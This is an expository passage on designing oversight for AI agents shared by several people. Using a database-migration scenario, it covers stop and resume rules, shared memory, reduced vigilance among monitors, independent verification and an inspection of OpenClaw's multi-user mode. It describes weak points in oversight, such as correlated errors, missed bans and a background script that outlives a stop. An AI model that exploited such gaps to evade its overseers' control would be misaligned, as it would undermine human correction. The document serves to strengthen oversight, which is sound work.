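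In the paper's model, each person's estimate of the action's value is the true value plus a random error, and p depends on how harmful the action is. If the harm equals one standard deviation of these errors, p is 0.16, and with four people the chance of the mistake is about 50%. This can happen even if nobody is biased, because the most optimistic person decides for the group.

The same calculation gives the rate of false stops. If any one of five people can stop the agent, and each wrongly wants to stop a harmless task with probability 0.1, they will interrupt 41% of harmless tasks. Requiring two people to agree would reduce this to 8%, but they would also miss more real dangers. The last column below assumes that each overseer notices a real danger with probability 0.3.

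| People who must agree, out of five | Chance of a mistaken stop or resumption | Chance of stopping a dangerous task |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 83% |
| Two | 8% | 47% |
| Three | 1% | 16% |

Requiring a second person to approve a stop is a bad idea if a false stop wastes an hour and a missed danger destroys the database. Requiring a second person to approve resuming prevents most mistaken restarts and usually adds a short delay. A team whose agent runs a live payment service might decide differently about stops.

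People can also correct for the curse themselves, by asking why nobody else has acted. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious people should be when good and bad actions are equally likely and people's errors are about as large as the values at stake. Someone who decides alone should act if they estimate the action's value to be above 0. If two people can each act, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and if four people can, only on an estimate above 1. But Ana can draw a conclusion from her colleagues' inaction only if they have considered resuming, and at 10:20 Chloe may not have noticed that the agent has stopped.

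Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour caution. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought this wrong. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession. For overseers, such cases are a good reason to let one person stop the agent against everyone else's wishes, because that person may have seen what the others missed. They are a weaker reason to let one person resume it, because the work can usually wait while that person tries to persuade a colleague.

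### When everyone is wrong together

The 8% figure assumes that the overseers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all five rely on the same status page, which wrongly shows a good backup 10% of the time. Each person is still wrong as often as before, but all five are now wrong at once. The chance that at least two favour resuming is therefore 10%, the same as the chance that at least one does. Requiring a second approval, or even a fifth, no longer prevents any mistaken resumptions.

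Ana can create the same problem by telling Chloe "It only crashed." If Chloe approves because of that message, the agent has two approvals but only one person's judgement behind them. The harness should therefore show Ben's stop and his reason to Chloe before it shows her Ana's request, and let her inspect the backup herself. She may still check less carefully because she knows Ana has already looked.

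### What a stop should carry

Chloe can judge the stop for herself only if it comes with enough information.

| Field | Ben's stop | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Ben, security | Ana doesn't know whom to ring |
| When | 10:10 | Ana can't tell whether Ben had seen the latest results |
| Why | Nobody has checked the backup | Ana takes the stop for a crash |
| What is half done | Six tables copied, none deleted, nightly backup turned off | Nobody turns the nightly backup on again |
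| Condition for lifting it | Someone restores the backup on a test server and finds all six tables | Ana has to guess when it is safe to resume |

The harness can record who stopped the agent and when, and list most of the unfinished work. Ben has to add only the reason for stopping and the condition for resuming, and he can type them after the agent has stopped.

Hospitals have tested whether a standard format like this helps. At the end of a shift, doctors hand their patients over to a colleague who wasn't there, much as Ben leaves a stopped agent to Ana. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, introduced a format called I-PASS for doctors in training at nine hospitals. Each letter stands for one step, as *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* explains. The doctor going off shift says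 how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what still has to be done, and describes what might go wrong and how to respond. The colleague then acknowledges the handover by repeating the main points in their own words.

Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the hospitals just had healthier patients after the change. Spoken handovers took barely longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4.

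The format may explain only part of the improvement. The programme also trained the doctors and observed their handovers, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. As The Hospitalist (2015) points out, a before-and-after comparison can't establish the cause. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 written handovers. Handovers became more complete and stayed so for 18 months, but readmissions and complications did not change significantly. Some of those outcomes, such as urinary infections, may have had little to do with handovers.

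A doctor going off shift knows who is taking over, but Ben doesn't know who will press resume, so his note has to make sense to someone who has read nothing else.

Even a perfect note doesn't keep the agent stopped. OSHA distinguishes locks, which physically keep a machine off, from tags, which only warn people. A lock carries the name of the person who attached it, and normally only that person may remove it. OSHA cautions that a tag may give people a false sense of security. If a tag can't go on the switch itself, it must hang where anyone trying to use the switch will see it at once. A line of text beside the agent's resume button is like a well-placed tag, and to turn it into a lock, the harness would have to block the resume command.

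OSHA doesn't count a push button as cutting a machine off from its power. The agent's stop button is similarly limited, because a script the agent started in the background may go on deleting tables after the agent has stopped. Taking away the agent's permission to delete tables would block the script too.

### From 10:10 to 10:20 under two rules

Suppose Ben stops the agent at 10:10 and fills in the note within a minute. If anyone may resume, the morning could go like this:

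- **10:20.** Ana presses resume. She skims Ben's note, decides that the backup is probably fine, and confirms. The agent starts deleting.
- **10:22.** Ben notices and stops the agent again. Two tables are gone.
- **10:25.** Chloe, worried about her noon deadline, resumes it.

Ana now knows that she is overriding Ben. But Ben can only press stop again each time she resumes the agent, and it may delete another table before he does.

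Now suppose that only Ben can lift his stop alone, and that otherwise two other people must agree to lift it:

- **10:20.** Ana presses resume. The harness shows her Ben's note, keeps the agent stopped, and sends her request to Ben and Chloe.
- **10:23.** Chloe reads the note and says that she only needs customers on the new server by noon. She asks whether the agent could do that part now.
- **10:25.** Ben agrees. The agent starts moving customers over, without permission to delete anything.

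If each of the three wrongly favours resuming with probability 0.1, independently, the chance of a mistake is 27% under the first rule. Under the second it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or 11%, and nearly all of that comes from Ben's power to lift the stop alone. He knows why he stopped the agent, so he is probably wrong less often. If his probability is 0.01, the chance of a mistake falls to 20% under the first rule and 2% under the second.

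Ana and Chloe may not be independent, though, since both want the move finished. The harness could ask them whether anyone has restored the backup and found all six tables, as well as whether they approve. They could still overrule Ben, but they would have to do it knowingly.

The second rule can also let absent colleagues block a restart. If Ben has boarded a flight and Chloe is ill, Ana can't resume the agent, however good her reasons. Suppose Ben and Chloe would both agree with Ana and can each be reached 80% of the time. If only Ben could lift the stop, Ana would be unable to resume the agent 20% of the time. Because Chloe's agreement is also enough, this falls to 4% if their absences are independent. The real figure is probably higher, since both are likely to be away at night or on a public holiday.

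Industrial rules cover absent workers. At Hanford, a safety representative stands in for a worker who has gone home, and if the worker and the manager can't agree, the union's safety representative and senior managers settle the matter. OSHA lets an employer remove an absent worker's lock under a written procedure. The employer must confirm that the worker isn't on site, make every reasonable effort to reach them, and make sure they know the lock has been removed before they start work again. Similarly, another member of the security team could lift Ben's stop, and the harness could tell him before he next uses the agent.

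It seems better to limit what an absent person can block than to let the stop lapse after an hour, which some teams might prefer. If the stop lapsed, the agent could delete the tables just because Ben was on a plane. If anyone may resume work that the agent can undo, and only deletions need approval from Ben or two others, Ben's absence costs the company little more than the storage for six old tables.

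### Corrections that outlast the task

A stop ends when somebody lifts it, but a correction can last for months if the agent saves it. Many agents have a memory, meaning notes that the harness stores and adds to the prompt in later tasks. Standing instructions, which the harness includes in every task, have the same effect. If a team shares the memory, one person's correction changes the agent's behavior for everyone, including people who never saw the conversation it came from.

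The Chinese technology company Tencent released Team Memory in August 2026. Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026) says that the product turns a team's conversations, documents and code into memory that any agent can use. In *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (2026), Kerner reports that new entries are private until someone shares them, and that each has an owner and a version. But Kerner found nothing in the documentation about how to correct or expire a fact that other agents have already used, or about what happens when two entries conflict. A wrong fact can affect more people in a shared memory than in a private one, because it reaches every agent that reads the entry.

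Suppose Ana tells the agent in March that the customer database has a nightly backup, and the agent saves this in memory for the whole team. In June someone turns the backup off. In July, Ana and Chloe each ask the agent whether it can safely delete some old tables, and both get the same wrong answer. The memory has the same effect as the faulty status page, so requiring approval from both of them would not help.

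With **versioning**, every edit creates a new version marked with its author and date, and the old one remains available so the team can restore it. If the harness also records which version each task used, the team can find the tasks that relied on the error. They still have to repair whatever the agent did in those tasks.

**Expiry** removes entries that nobody has renewed. GitHub (2026) deletes the shared memories of its coding agent, Copilot, after 28 days. It also stores each fact about a project with a reference to the supporting code, which the agent checks before using the fact. This works well for facts about code, but an instruction such as "ask Ben before deleting anything" has no code to check it against. Expiry is also riskier for bans than for permissions, because the agent has to ask again when a permission expires but may delete something when a ban does. A ban should therefore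 end when someone confirms that its condition is met, while a permission can end on a set date.

**Notice** tells people that an entry affects them. Since May 2026, Copilot's request to save a memory has stated whether the entry will be personal or visible to everyone who contributes to the project (GitHub, 2026). That helps the person saving the entry, but their colleagues also need to know. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent memory, argues that saving something to shared memory should never silently widen its scope. The agent should ask Ben before turning his ban for this move into a rule for every database, and then tell the people who use those databases. It should also mention the rule when applying it: "I'm waiting because of Ben's rule from March."

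**Contest** means that people can challenge an entry. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) recommends explicit rules about who may create, approve, edit, delete or share each memory. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would require evidence and a review before an entry is shared. A review takes time, so it suits lasting rules better than urgent bans. Anyone affected by an existing entry should also be able to mark it as disputed. Until a named person decides, the agent should take the more cautious course by obeying a disputed ban and not using a disputed permission.

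Putting names on entries helps people trace them, but it doesn't reliably stop a model from applying them to the wrong person. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) labelled each saved preference with its owner and told the models to put the current user's preferences first, but some models still followed someone else's. One user wanted extra ice in a milk tea, but the model followed an earlier order from another user, who had asked for the same drink hot. The harness can prevent some of these mistakes by leaving out entries that don't concern the current user or task.

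## When overseers should not see everything at once

Most of the problems between Ana, Ben and Chloe so far came from seeing too little. But an interface that showed each of them everything the others did in real time would cause other problems. People may watch less carefully when they know colleagues are watching too, and they may adopt a colleague's judgement instead of forming their own. The interface would also interrupt their work with notices and reveal confidential instructions.

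### Watching less because others are watching

If the screen says "Ana, Ben and Chloe are following the agent", each of them might monitor it a little less carefully. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested this with 36 people who ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check an automatic controller, which reported on a reaction chamber 144 times. Participants could verify each report by opening two readings. Some participants believed that they alone were responsible. The researchers told the others that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same reports, and that only the team's result would count.

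People working alone fully checked 112 reports on average, while those with a partner checked 85. Between them, two partners checked 125 different reports, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Two people working independently, each checking as often as those who worked alone, would have covered about 137. Over time, people with a partner checked slightly less and people working alone checked slightly more, so the gap between them grew.

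Psychologists call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. The controller never failed in that experiment, so the experiment could not measure missed failures. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which it did fail. Participants who shared the job and expected only a team result each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and two partners together did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and teams then did better than individuals.

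This suggests that hiding colleagues from each other would not solve the problem. Participants in the 2016 experiment could not see what their partner was checking, but they still did less, apparently just because they knew that they had a partner and that nobody would look at their individual results. Ana also knows that she has colleagues, whatever the screen shows. A line such as "Ben is checking the backup", with a record of whether he did, would probably keep people more alert than a list of everyone who is following.

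When people check one after another, it can matter whether the second person sees the first one's results. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E. When second inspectors could not see the first inspector's marks, neither inspector put in less effort than people working alone. Pairs found 71% of the letters, compared with 40% for one person. In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner and spent 7.0 seconds per image. This was significantly less than the first inspectors' 8.9 seconds, but not significantly less than the 7.6 seconds of people working alone. Pairs still found almost twice as many letters as one person.

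Overseers usually have other work to do, which may make this worse. In an earlier study that Cymek summarises, second inspectors also had other tasks to do at the same time, and they cut their effort considerably when they saw a reliable partner's results.

The partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected and marked. Every defect was marked on the first three quarters of the boards, but five defects after that were not. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while those with the robot found 3.3.

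Both groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered about the same area and said they had tried hard. The researchers suspect that people with the robot looked at the boards without taking in as much. An overseer could read an agent's reports in the same way, and neither a read receipt nor a record of how long the page was open would reveal it. Airports address a similar problem by adding fake weapons to some luggage scans. A team could occasionally put a known error into the agent's reports on a test database and see who notices.

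### Copying a colleague's answer

Ana, Ben and Chloe sometimes have to estimate or judge things, such as how long the backup check will take. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied what happens when people see each other's estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student answered every question five times, alone in a cubicle. Between answers, they saw either nothing, the group's average or everyone's estimates. The researchers paid them for accuracy, so nobody gained by agreeing with the group.

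When students saw others' estimates, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, and a group's answers can sometimes be so close together that none is near the truth.

An equation that Lorenz and colleagues use explains how this can happen. If n people give estimates xᵢ with mean x̄, and the true value is t, then

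(t − x̄)² + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² = (1/n) Σᵢ (t − xᵢ)².

The first term is the group's error, the second is the diversity of its estimates, and the right-hand side is the average error of its members. Suppose the backup check will really take five hours.

| | Ana | Chloe | Ben | Mean | Group's error | Diversity | Members' average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the others' estimates | 2 h | 4 h | 6 h | 4 h | 1 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
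| After seeing them | 3.5 h | 4 h | 4.5 h | 4 h | 1 | 0.17 | 1.17 |

Ana and Ben have both moved closer to the truth, but the group's mean is as wrong as before. The right answer was within the original range of two to six hours but is outside the new one. Chloe might now promise customers that the check will take four and a half hours at most.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the students' individual estimates had improved. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted this but pointed out that, by the equation, the members' average error has to fall if diversity falls while the group's error stays the same. Rauhut calls the group's state "collective tunnel vision", because its members are more confident and their answers closer together, while the truth often lies near the edge of their range. An outsider who consults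 the group may wrongly assume that the truth lies in the middle.

Other experiments found that seeing others' answers can also help a group. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) had people in networks of 40 answer alone and then revise their answers after seeing other people's. They found that this reliably made the group more accurate when no member was much more influential than the rest.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, explain part of the disagreement by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few people started with extremely high estimates, which distort a simple average, groups tended to do better if some members had more influence than others. When the first estimates were spread more evenly, equal influence worked better.

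A team seldom knows in advance which case it is in. But in all four experiments, people answered alone before they saw anyone else's answer, and overseers can do the same. Suppose Ana and Chloe are deciding whether the backup is good. Each looks at the test results, enters "good", "bad" or "can't tell" with a reason, and only then sees what the other entered. They can then discuss it and change their minds, and the log keeps both the first and final answers.

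The interface should hold back only the verdicts. Both women need the test results and Ben's reason for stopping the agent before they answer, so that their independent judgments are informed. The main drawback is that the faster one has to wait for the slower one, so the team needs a deadline. Independent checks may also raise more false alarms. Cymek mentions a mammography study in which radiologists who could not see a colleague's diagnosis found marginally more cancers, with slightly more false alarms. While the agent is stopped, a false alarm about the backup only adds some delay.

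### A two-person rule in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires separate judgements in one situation, remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a street camera with a list of wanted people (Article 14(5), as adopted in 2024). An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone. It also exempts uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

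The rule does not apply yet. Its original start date was 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm DLA Piper, an amendment has postponed the requirements for this group of systems to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then must comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified.

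The word "separately" matters because the benefit of a second reviewer depends on how independently the two judge. If each reviewer independently catches 70% of false matches, at least one of them catches 1 − 0.3², or 91%. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the figure stays at 70%. The article does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer. Under one of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, it can be enough for the system's log to record the two verifications automatically. Such a log could show two clicks a second apart without showing that both people had examined the faces.

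Article 14(5) doesn't apply to a customer database. A team could still adopt the same rule for deletions and other actions it can't undo, and have the harness hide the first answer until the second person has given theirs.

### The cost of every notice

In the pipeline experiments described earlier, seeing a partner's actions made some tasks faster, but each person had only one partner to follow. If N overseers each act k times an hour and everyone gets a notice of everyone else's actions, each person receives k(N − 1) notices an hour. At ten actions an hour each, that is 20 notices per person in a team of three and 90 in a team of ten. If the interface also announces every time somebody reads a notice, each person gets another k(N − 1)² announcements an hour, or 810 in the team of ten.

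*Techniques for Addressing Fundamental Privacy and Disruption Tradeoffs in Awareness Support Systems* (Hudson and Smith, 1996) describes the problem in offices linked by video and sound. Sending more information from a person's desk lets colleagues know more about that person, but it reduces the person's privacy and disturbs the colleagues' work more.

Reciprocity, the rule that people can watch you only if you can see them doing so, is a common remedy for lost privacy, but it can increase the disturbance. In a shared video system, someone who glances around the virtual office may therefore change what appears on several colleagues' screens. The notice "Ana is viewing your message" applies the same rule.

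Hudson and Smith argue from their experience of designing such systems, and did not measure how much work people lost to interruptions. Roecker and Magerkurth (2007) dispute the common assumption that the trade-off is fundamental. Hudson and Smith's own prototypes show that designers can reduce it by choosing carefully what to send. One prototype displayed an old photo of an empty room and darkened the parts where a camera had just detected movement. Colleagues could see that someone was at the desk, but no live picture left that person's computer. Another muffled speech until the words were unintelligible, so people could hear that a conversation was going on but not what it was about.

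An interface for overseers could be similarly discreet. A receipt can appear beside Ben's message, where he will find it if he looks, instead of popping up on his screen. Next to each table, Ana could see a small count of the new instructions that concern it.

A notice should interrupt someone only if waiting would cause harm. When Ben stops the agent at 10:10, the tables are safe, so Ana's phone doesn't need to ring in her meeting. She needs to see the stop at 10:20, before she can resume the agent. But if the stop has left the nightly backup off, someone who can turn it back on should hear about it before that night.

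Hudson and Smith recommend giving the receiver at least some control over interruptions. Ana could mute progress reports and receipts without much risk. She should not be able to mute the notice beside the resume button, but it would rarely disturb her because it appears only when she is about to override Ben.

### Who else can read the answer

Suppose Ben asks the agent in the shared thread, "Which accounts logged in to the customer database last night?" Ben is allowed to read the login records, but Ana and Chloe are not. If the harness checks only Ben's permissions, the agent posts the records in the thread, where all three can read them.

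The harness therefore has to check the audience as well as the person asking. Let R be the set of people who may read a piece of information, p the person who asks for it, and A everyone who can read the place where the agent will post it. The agent may post it there only if

p ∈ R and A ⊆ R.

Ben has the right to have the agent retrieve the answer to his question, but not everyone who would see a shared reply is allowed to read it, so the agent should answer him privately. The agent should also check the requester's right to have information retrieved when the answer goes to someone else. For example, if Ana tells the agent to send the login records to the security team, everyone on the team may read them, but she has no right to make the agent retrieve them.

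Muses-Bench tests whether models keep private information from unauthorised users, but each user has a private session, so it doesn't test what happens when others can read the reply. Giving everyone in a channel the same access, as Claude Tag does, makes permissions simpler to check. It protects confidential information only if whoever sets up the channel makes sure that every member is allowed to read everything the agent can.

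Even a correct check at the moment of posting leaves several gaps:

- **Later readers.** A contractor who joins the channel next week can read today's answers. The agent could post a link instead of the text, so that the harness can check each person who opens it.
- **The model's context.** If the private answer to Ben enters the shared context, the model may repeat it when Ana asks a related question. The harness should keep it in a separate conversation and pass on only what the shared task requires, such as "delete nothing".
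- **Indirect hints.** A refusal that mentions "an ongoing investigation" reveals that there is one. So might a visible tool call that searches the login records for Chloe's name.

The audience check also becomes stricter as a channel grows. In a channel of fifty people, one member without access is enough to block an answer. People may find this so annoying that they give everyone too much access. Private replies and smaller threads seem a better solution, but both leave some overseers with less information.

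Confidentiality is the strongest of the four reasons for hiding something permanently. It usually justifies hiding the content of an instruction or the reason for it, but not its effect on colleagues' work. Ana may have no right to know why Ben wants the tables kept, but she needs to know that the agent won't delete them.

### What to show, and when

How much colleagues should see, and how soon, depends on the type of action.

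| What an overseer does | When colleagues should see it | What they should see |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the agent, bans an action or gives an instruction that conflicts with a colleague's | At once, and again when they are about to override it | Who did it, what it affects, why, and what would lift or resolve it |
| Judges whether something is safe or correct | After they have given their own judgement, or when the deadline passes | Everyone's first answer, with reasons and later changes |
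| Gives a confidential instruction | At once, but only in part | That it exists, its effect on their work, who gave it and who can review it |
| Gives a routine instruction | Whenever they look | The full text in the log |

"At once" means that the information appears on the screen immediately, not that everyone gets an alert. An overseer who judges that something is dangerous should say so without waiting for the others, but a judgement that everything is fine can wait. If Chloe opens the backup and finds it empty, she should say so immediately, even if Ana has not answered yet. This may influence Ana, but if Chloe waits, someone might resume the agent before she speaks.

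An action can also fall into two rows. If Ben orders a stop for a secret reason, the first row applies to the stop and the third row applies to the reason.

### A stop with a secret reason

Suppose that at 10:08 Ben learns that an intruder may have been using a colleague's account to alter customer records. The old tables are evidence. He doesn't know whose account it is, and the intruder may be reading the thread, so he can't explain himself there. At 10:10 he stops the agent, and Ana and Chloe see this:

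"Ben (security) stopped the agent at 10:10. Nobody may change or delete the old tables. The reason is restricted. Dana, head of security, can review it. The next update will come by 11:30."

At 10:20 Ana knows that this isn't a crash, what she must leave alone and whom to ring. She also knows that Chloe has the same information. Neither of them knows the reason, but the notice makes that clear, so they won't mistake their guesses for the full explanation.

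An incomplete reason for a stop is dangerous if colleagues take it for the whole condition for lifting it. If Ben repeated only his earlier reason, that nobody has checked the backup, he would be telling the truth and would not alert the intruder. But Ana could then arrange the check, find that the backup is good and reasonably conclude that the agent may delete the tables. Ben could mention the backup only if he also wrote in the notice that a good backup would not lift the stop.

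An intruder who reads the word "restricted" may guess that security is investigating. If that risk is too great, Ben can remove the agent's permission to delete tables and shorten the notice to "Deletion is unavailable; contact Dana." This reveals less to an intruder, but it also gives Ana less information for planning. Ben should not let the agent appear ready to delete the tables, because Ana might then delete them herself.

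The earlier rule that two other people can lift Ben's stop no longer works if those two are Ana and Chloe, who can't see the evidence. Dana and another member of the security team would have to decide instead. Each should read the evidence and record an answer before seeing the other's. Ana and Chloe can still tell them what harm a delay would do, which Ben may not know.

A secret reason also makes it easy for Ben to win an argument, since his colleagues can't challenge a reason they aren't allowed to read. Dana's review is the main protection against this. If she finds at 11:30 that the evidence doesn't justify the stop, she and her colleague can lift it, and the thread should show that they did, even if the evidence is never revealed there.

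## Judging an oversight interface

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are choosing software for their next shared agent. They can't tell from a list of features whether Ana would have noticed Ben stopping the agent. Groupware researchers can investigate such questions quickly by having experts inspect the interface, or more slowly by studying people who use it.

### Inspecting the interface

In a heuristic evaluation, several inspectors check an interface against a list of general rules and note where it breaks them. The usual rules are for single-user software. In *Heuristic Evaluation of Groupware Based on the Mechanics of Collaboration*, Baker, Greenberg and Gutwin (2001) wrote eight rules for groupware. They based them on the mechanics of collaboration, the small actions that people need in any shared workspace, such as communicating, keeping track of each other and protecting their work.

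Under these rules, the software should let people talk, gesture, see each other at work, see objects change, protect their work, switch between working alone and together, coordinate, and find each other. The rule about objects also means that colleagues should see someone choosing a command before it takes effect. Baker and colleagues call this process feedthrough. If Ana were about to resume a shared agent, Ben would see this while he could still object.

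The protection rule is about preventing people from accidentally destroying each other's work. Many systems leave this to the users, who are good at avoiding conflicts when they can see what the others are doing. Baker and colleagues caution that this may not be acceptable if a conflict would destroy work, and that it works badly if people see each other's actions late, both of which are true in Ana's case.

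Baker, Greenberg and Gutwin (2002), in *Empirical Development of a Heuristic Evaluation Methodology for Shared Workspace Groupware*, tested the rules with 27 inspectors and two programs. They found 105 different problems in total. One inspector found 22% of them on average, and five found about 50–60%. If inspectors found problems independently and every problem were equally easy to spot, five would find 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71%. The real figure is lower because some problems are hard for almost everyone to see. Even 50–60% may be too high, since nobody knows how many problems all 27 missed. A single inspector found only 36% of the major problems, so Ana's team should not rely on one person's opinion.

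Inspectors can also be wrong about whether a group will manage with the software. Steves, Morse and colleagues (2001), in *A Comparison of Usage Evaluation and Inspection Methods for Assessing Groupware Usability*, studied five researchers who used Teamwave Workplace for two and a half months to plan welding experiments. Four inspectors examined the program separately. Just over half of the ten main problems found in the usage study were also among the inspectors' top ten. The inspectors all concluded that the program had too many problems to support the group, but the group was satisfied with it. The group's orderly meetings avoided many of the problems, and its previous system had been worse.

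The inspectors combined their results in an afternoon, while the study of real use took two analysts more than five months. Even then, Steves and colleagues had seen too few examples of coordination or assistance in real use to rate the program's support for either. Destructive overrides may be even rarer. If a team records 100 resumptions and none unknowingly overrides a colleague, the true rate could still be about 3%.

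### Walking through the morning

*Task Analysis for Groupware Usability Evaluation* (Pinelle, Gutwin and Greenberg, 2003) describes the groupware walkthrough, which concentrates on one group task. Evaluators write down the task's steps, including optional steps and different ways of doing the same thing. They then go through the steps with the interface and check whether it supports each one.

They tried this on an early design for home care workers, in which a nurse and a case manager discuss a patient's file from different places. They found that the recipient of a message might not notice it, and that the nurse would have trouble telling whether the manager was available. Pointing at a line in the file also failed if the other person had scrolled elsewhere.

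For the database move, an evaluator playing Ana would check what the screen shows at 10:20, before she presses resume. But an evaluator who has just played Ben already knows about the ban and may not realise how easy it is to miss. It would be better to give the roles to different people and keep them apart until the end.

The evaluators also have to choose which order of the morning's actions to test. Ana acts twice, Ben twice and Chloe once, so there are 5!/(2! × 2! × 1!) = 30 possible orders, even if each person's own actions stay in sequence. Pinelle and colleagues rely on the evaluators' judgement to pick reasonable paths, and acknowledge that observers may be unable to tell whether someone has noticed a change.

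### Stopping the clock and asking

A freeze test addresses that last problem. The researcher pauses a simulation, hides the displays and asks people what is going on. The best-known version is Endsley's SAGAT, whose questions cover what people perceive, understand and predict. In one flight simulator study, *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants turned away from the displays to answer 38 questions over six pauses.

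*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies. Of the 38 measurement tools they identified, SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, though the reviews raised concerns about its usability.

Critics object that freeze tests interrupt people and depend on memory. De Winter, Eisma, Cabrall and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, had 86 people watch six dials and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Their performance was only weakly related to their answers during the pauses, but it had a correlation of 0.78 with how often they looked at the right dial at the right moment.

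Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, examined 243 studies and concluded that SAGAT neither relies too heavily on memory nor disrupts people's work. Endsley invented SAGAT, so she is not a neutral judge, but her review draws on far more data than the dial study. Eye movements are also a better measure of awareness for dials than for instructions. Ana could look at Ben's ban without understanding that it applied to the deletions she had requested, and only asking her would reveal this.

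The researcher can also measure mutual awareness by asking Ana what Ben has told the agent, and asking Ben whether Ana knows. Ben's answer is correct if it matches what Ana knows. A correct "no" shows that Ben understands the situation, but also that the two don't yet have mutual awareness.

Moens and colleagues distinguish team awareness, which combines what all the members know, from shared awareness, which is the overlap in their knowledge. At 10:20, Ana, Ben and Chloe together know about the deletions, the ban, the stop and the deadline. Their team awareness is high, yet Ana still restarts the agent. A test for overseers should therefore score each person's knowledge separately before combining the scores.

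The questions can also influence the result. If the researcher asks Ana whether anyone has forbidden deletions, she will probably look for a ban as soon as the screen comes back. Only her first set of answers shows what she would have known without the test.

### OpenClaw's multi-user mode

OpenClaw documents its multi-user mode in enough detail for an inspection. It calls each conversation with an agent a session, and each session has three roles. The **creator** is whoever started the session, and this never changes. The **owner** is the person or agent currently responsible for it, and colleagues can assign a new owner at any time. The **participants**, normally up to 32, are the people and agents who have sent it input, which excludes people who only watch.

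Assigning a session to a new owner can change what the agent does, though it doesn't change who has access. According to OpenClaw, the owner's personal instructions can apply to later turns even when someone else starts them. If Ana assigns the session to Ben, the agent may follow Ben's personal instructions when it works on her later requests.

In the Control UI, avatars show who is connected or watching. When a colleague types, the others can see the unsent text in a pale bubble labelled "Typing · not sent". This preview is process feedthrough for instructions. It never reaches the model and disappears shortly after the person pauses or sends the message. The Control UI also shows messages waiting in the queue.

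A session can be Shared, Read-only, Suggest or Draft. Two of these modes could have caused trouble for Ben:

- **Suggest.** Ben can propose a message for a colleague to accept. If Ana accepts his ban, the agent receives it as her message, and his name appears only in a "Suggested by" label. An agent with the rule "only Ben may approve deletions" might then let Ana lift the ban, because it seems to be hers.
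- **Draft.** The session stays out of colleagues' sidebars until someone publishes it, although administrators can see it. If Ana had started the move as a draft, Ben might not have known about it at all.

The position of a name in a message also affects whom the message reaches. If Ben selects Ana's name and writes "@Ana, please don't let it delete anything", OpenClaw notifies Ana but doesn't pass the message to the running turn. The agent reads it only on its next turn, by which time the tables may be gone. If Ben puts her name at the end instead, the message can reach both Ana and the agent. He could easily get this wrong in a hurry, so the interface should show him whom he is addressing before he sends it.

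OpenClaw describes ownership, sidebar visibility and presence as "usability features, not security boundaries". Ben's avatar beside a session shows that he is responsible for it but doesn't stop Ana from instructing the agent.

### Grading the awareness elements

The table applies Gutwin and Greenberg's elements to OpenClaw's documentation. "Shown" means overseers can read the answer from a display. "Partly" means that they must work out part of the answer, or that the display covers only some cases. "Not shown" means the documentation for multi-user mode describes no such display.

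| Element | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Shown | Avatars mark who is connected or watching |
| Identity | Shown | Avatars mark who has sent input, if everyone signs in separately |
| Authorship | Partly | Messages carry names, but the agent's actions aren't linked to messages |
| Action | Partly | Colleagues see unsent typing, but not that someone is about to press stop or resume |
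| Intention | Partly | Colleagues can read reasons that people choose to write, but a stop doesn't require one |
| Artifact | Partly | A message may name a table, but nothing links it to that table |
| Location | Shown | A person's card lists the sessions they are watching, if the viewer has access to them |
| Gaze | Not shown | The interface doesn't show which message or result someone is reading |
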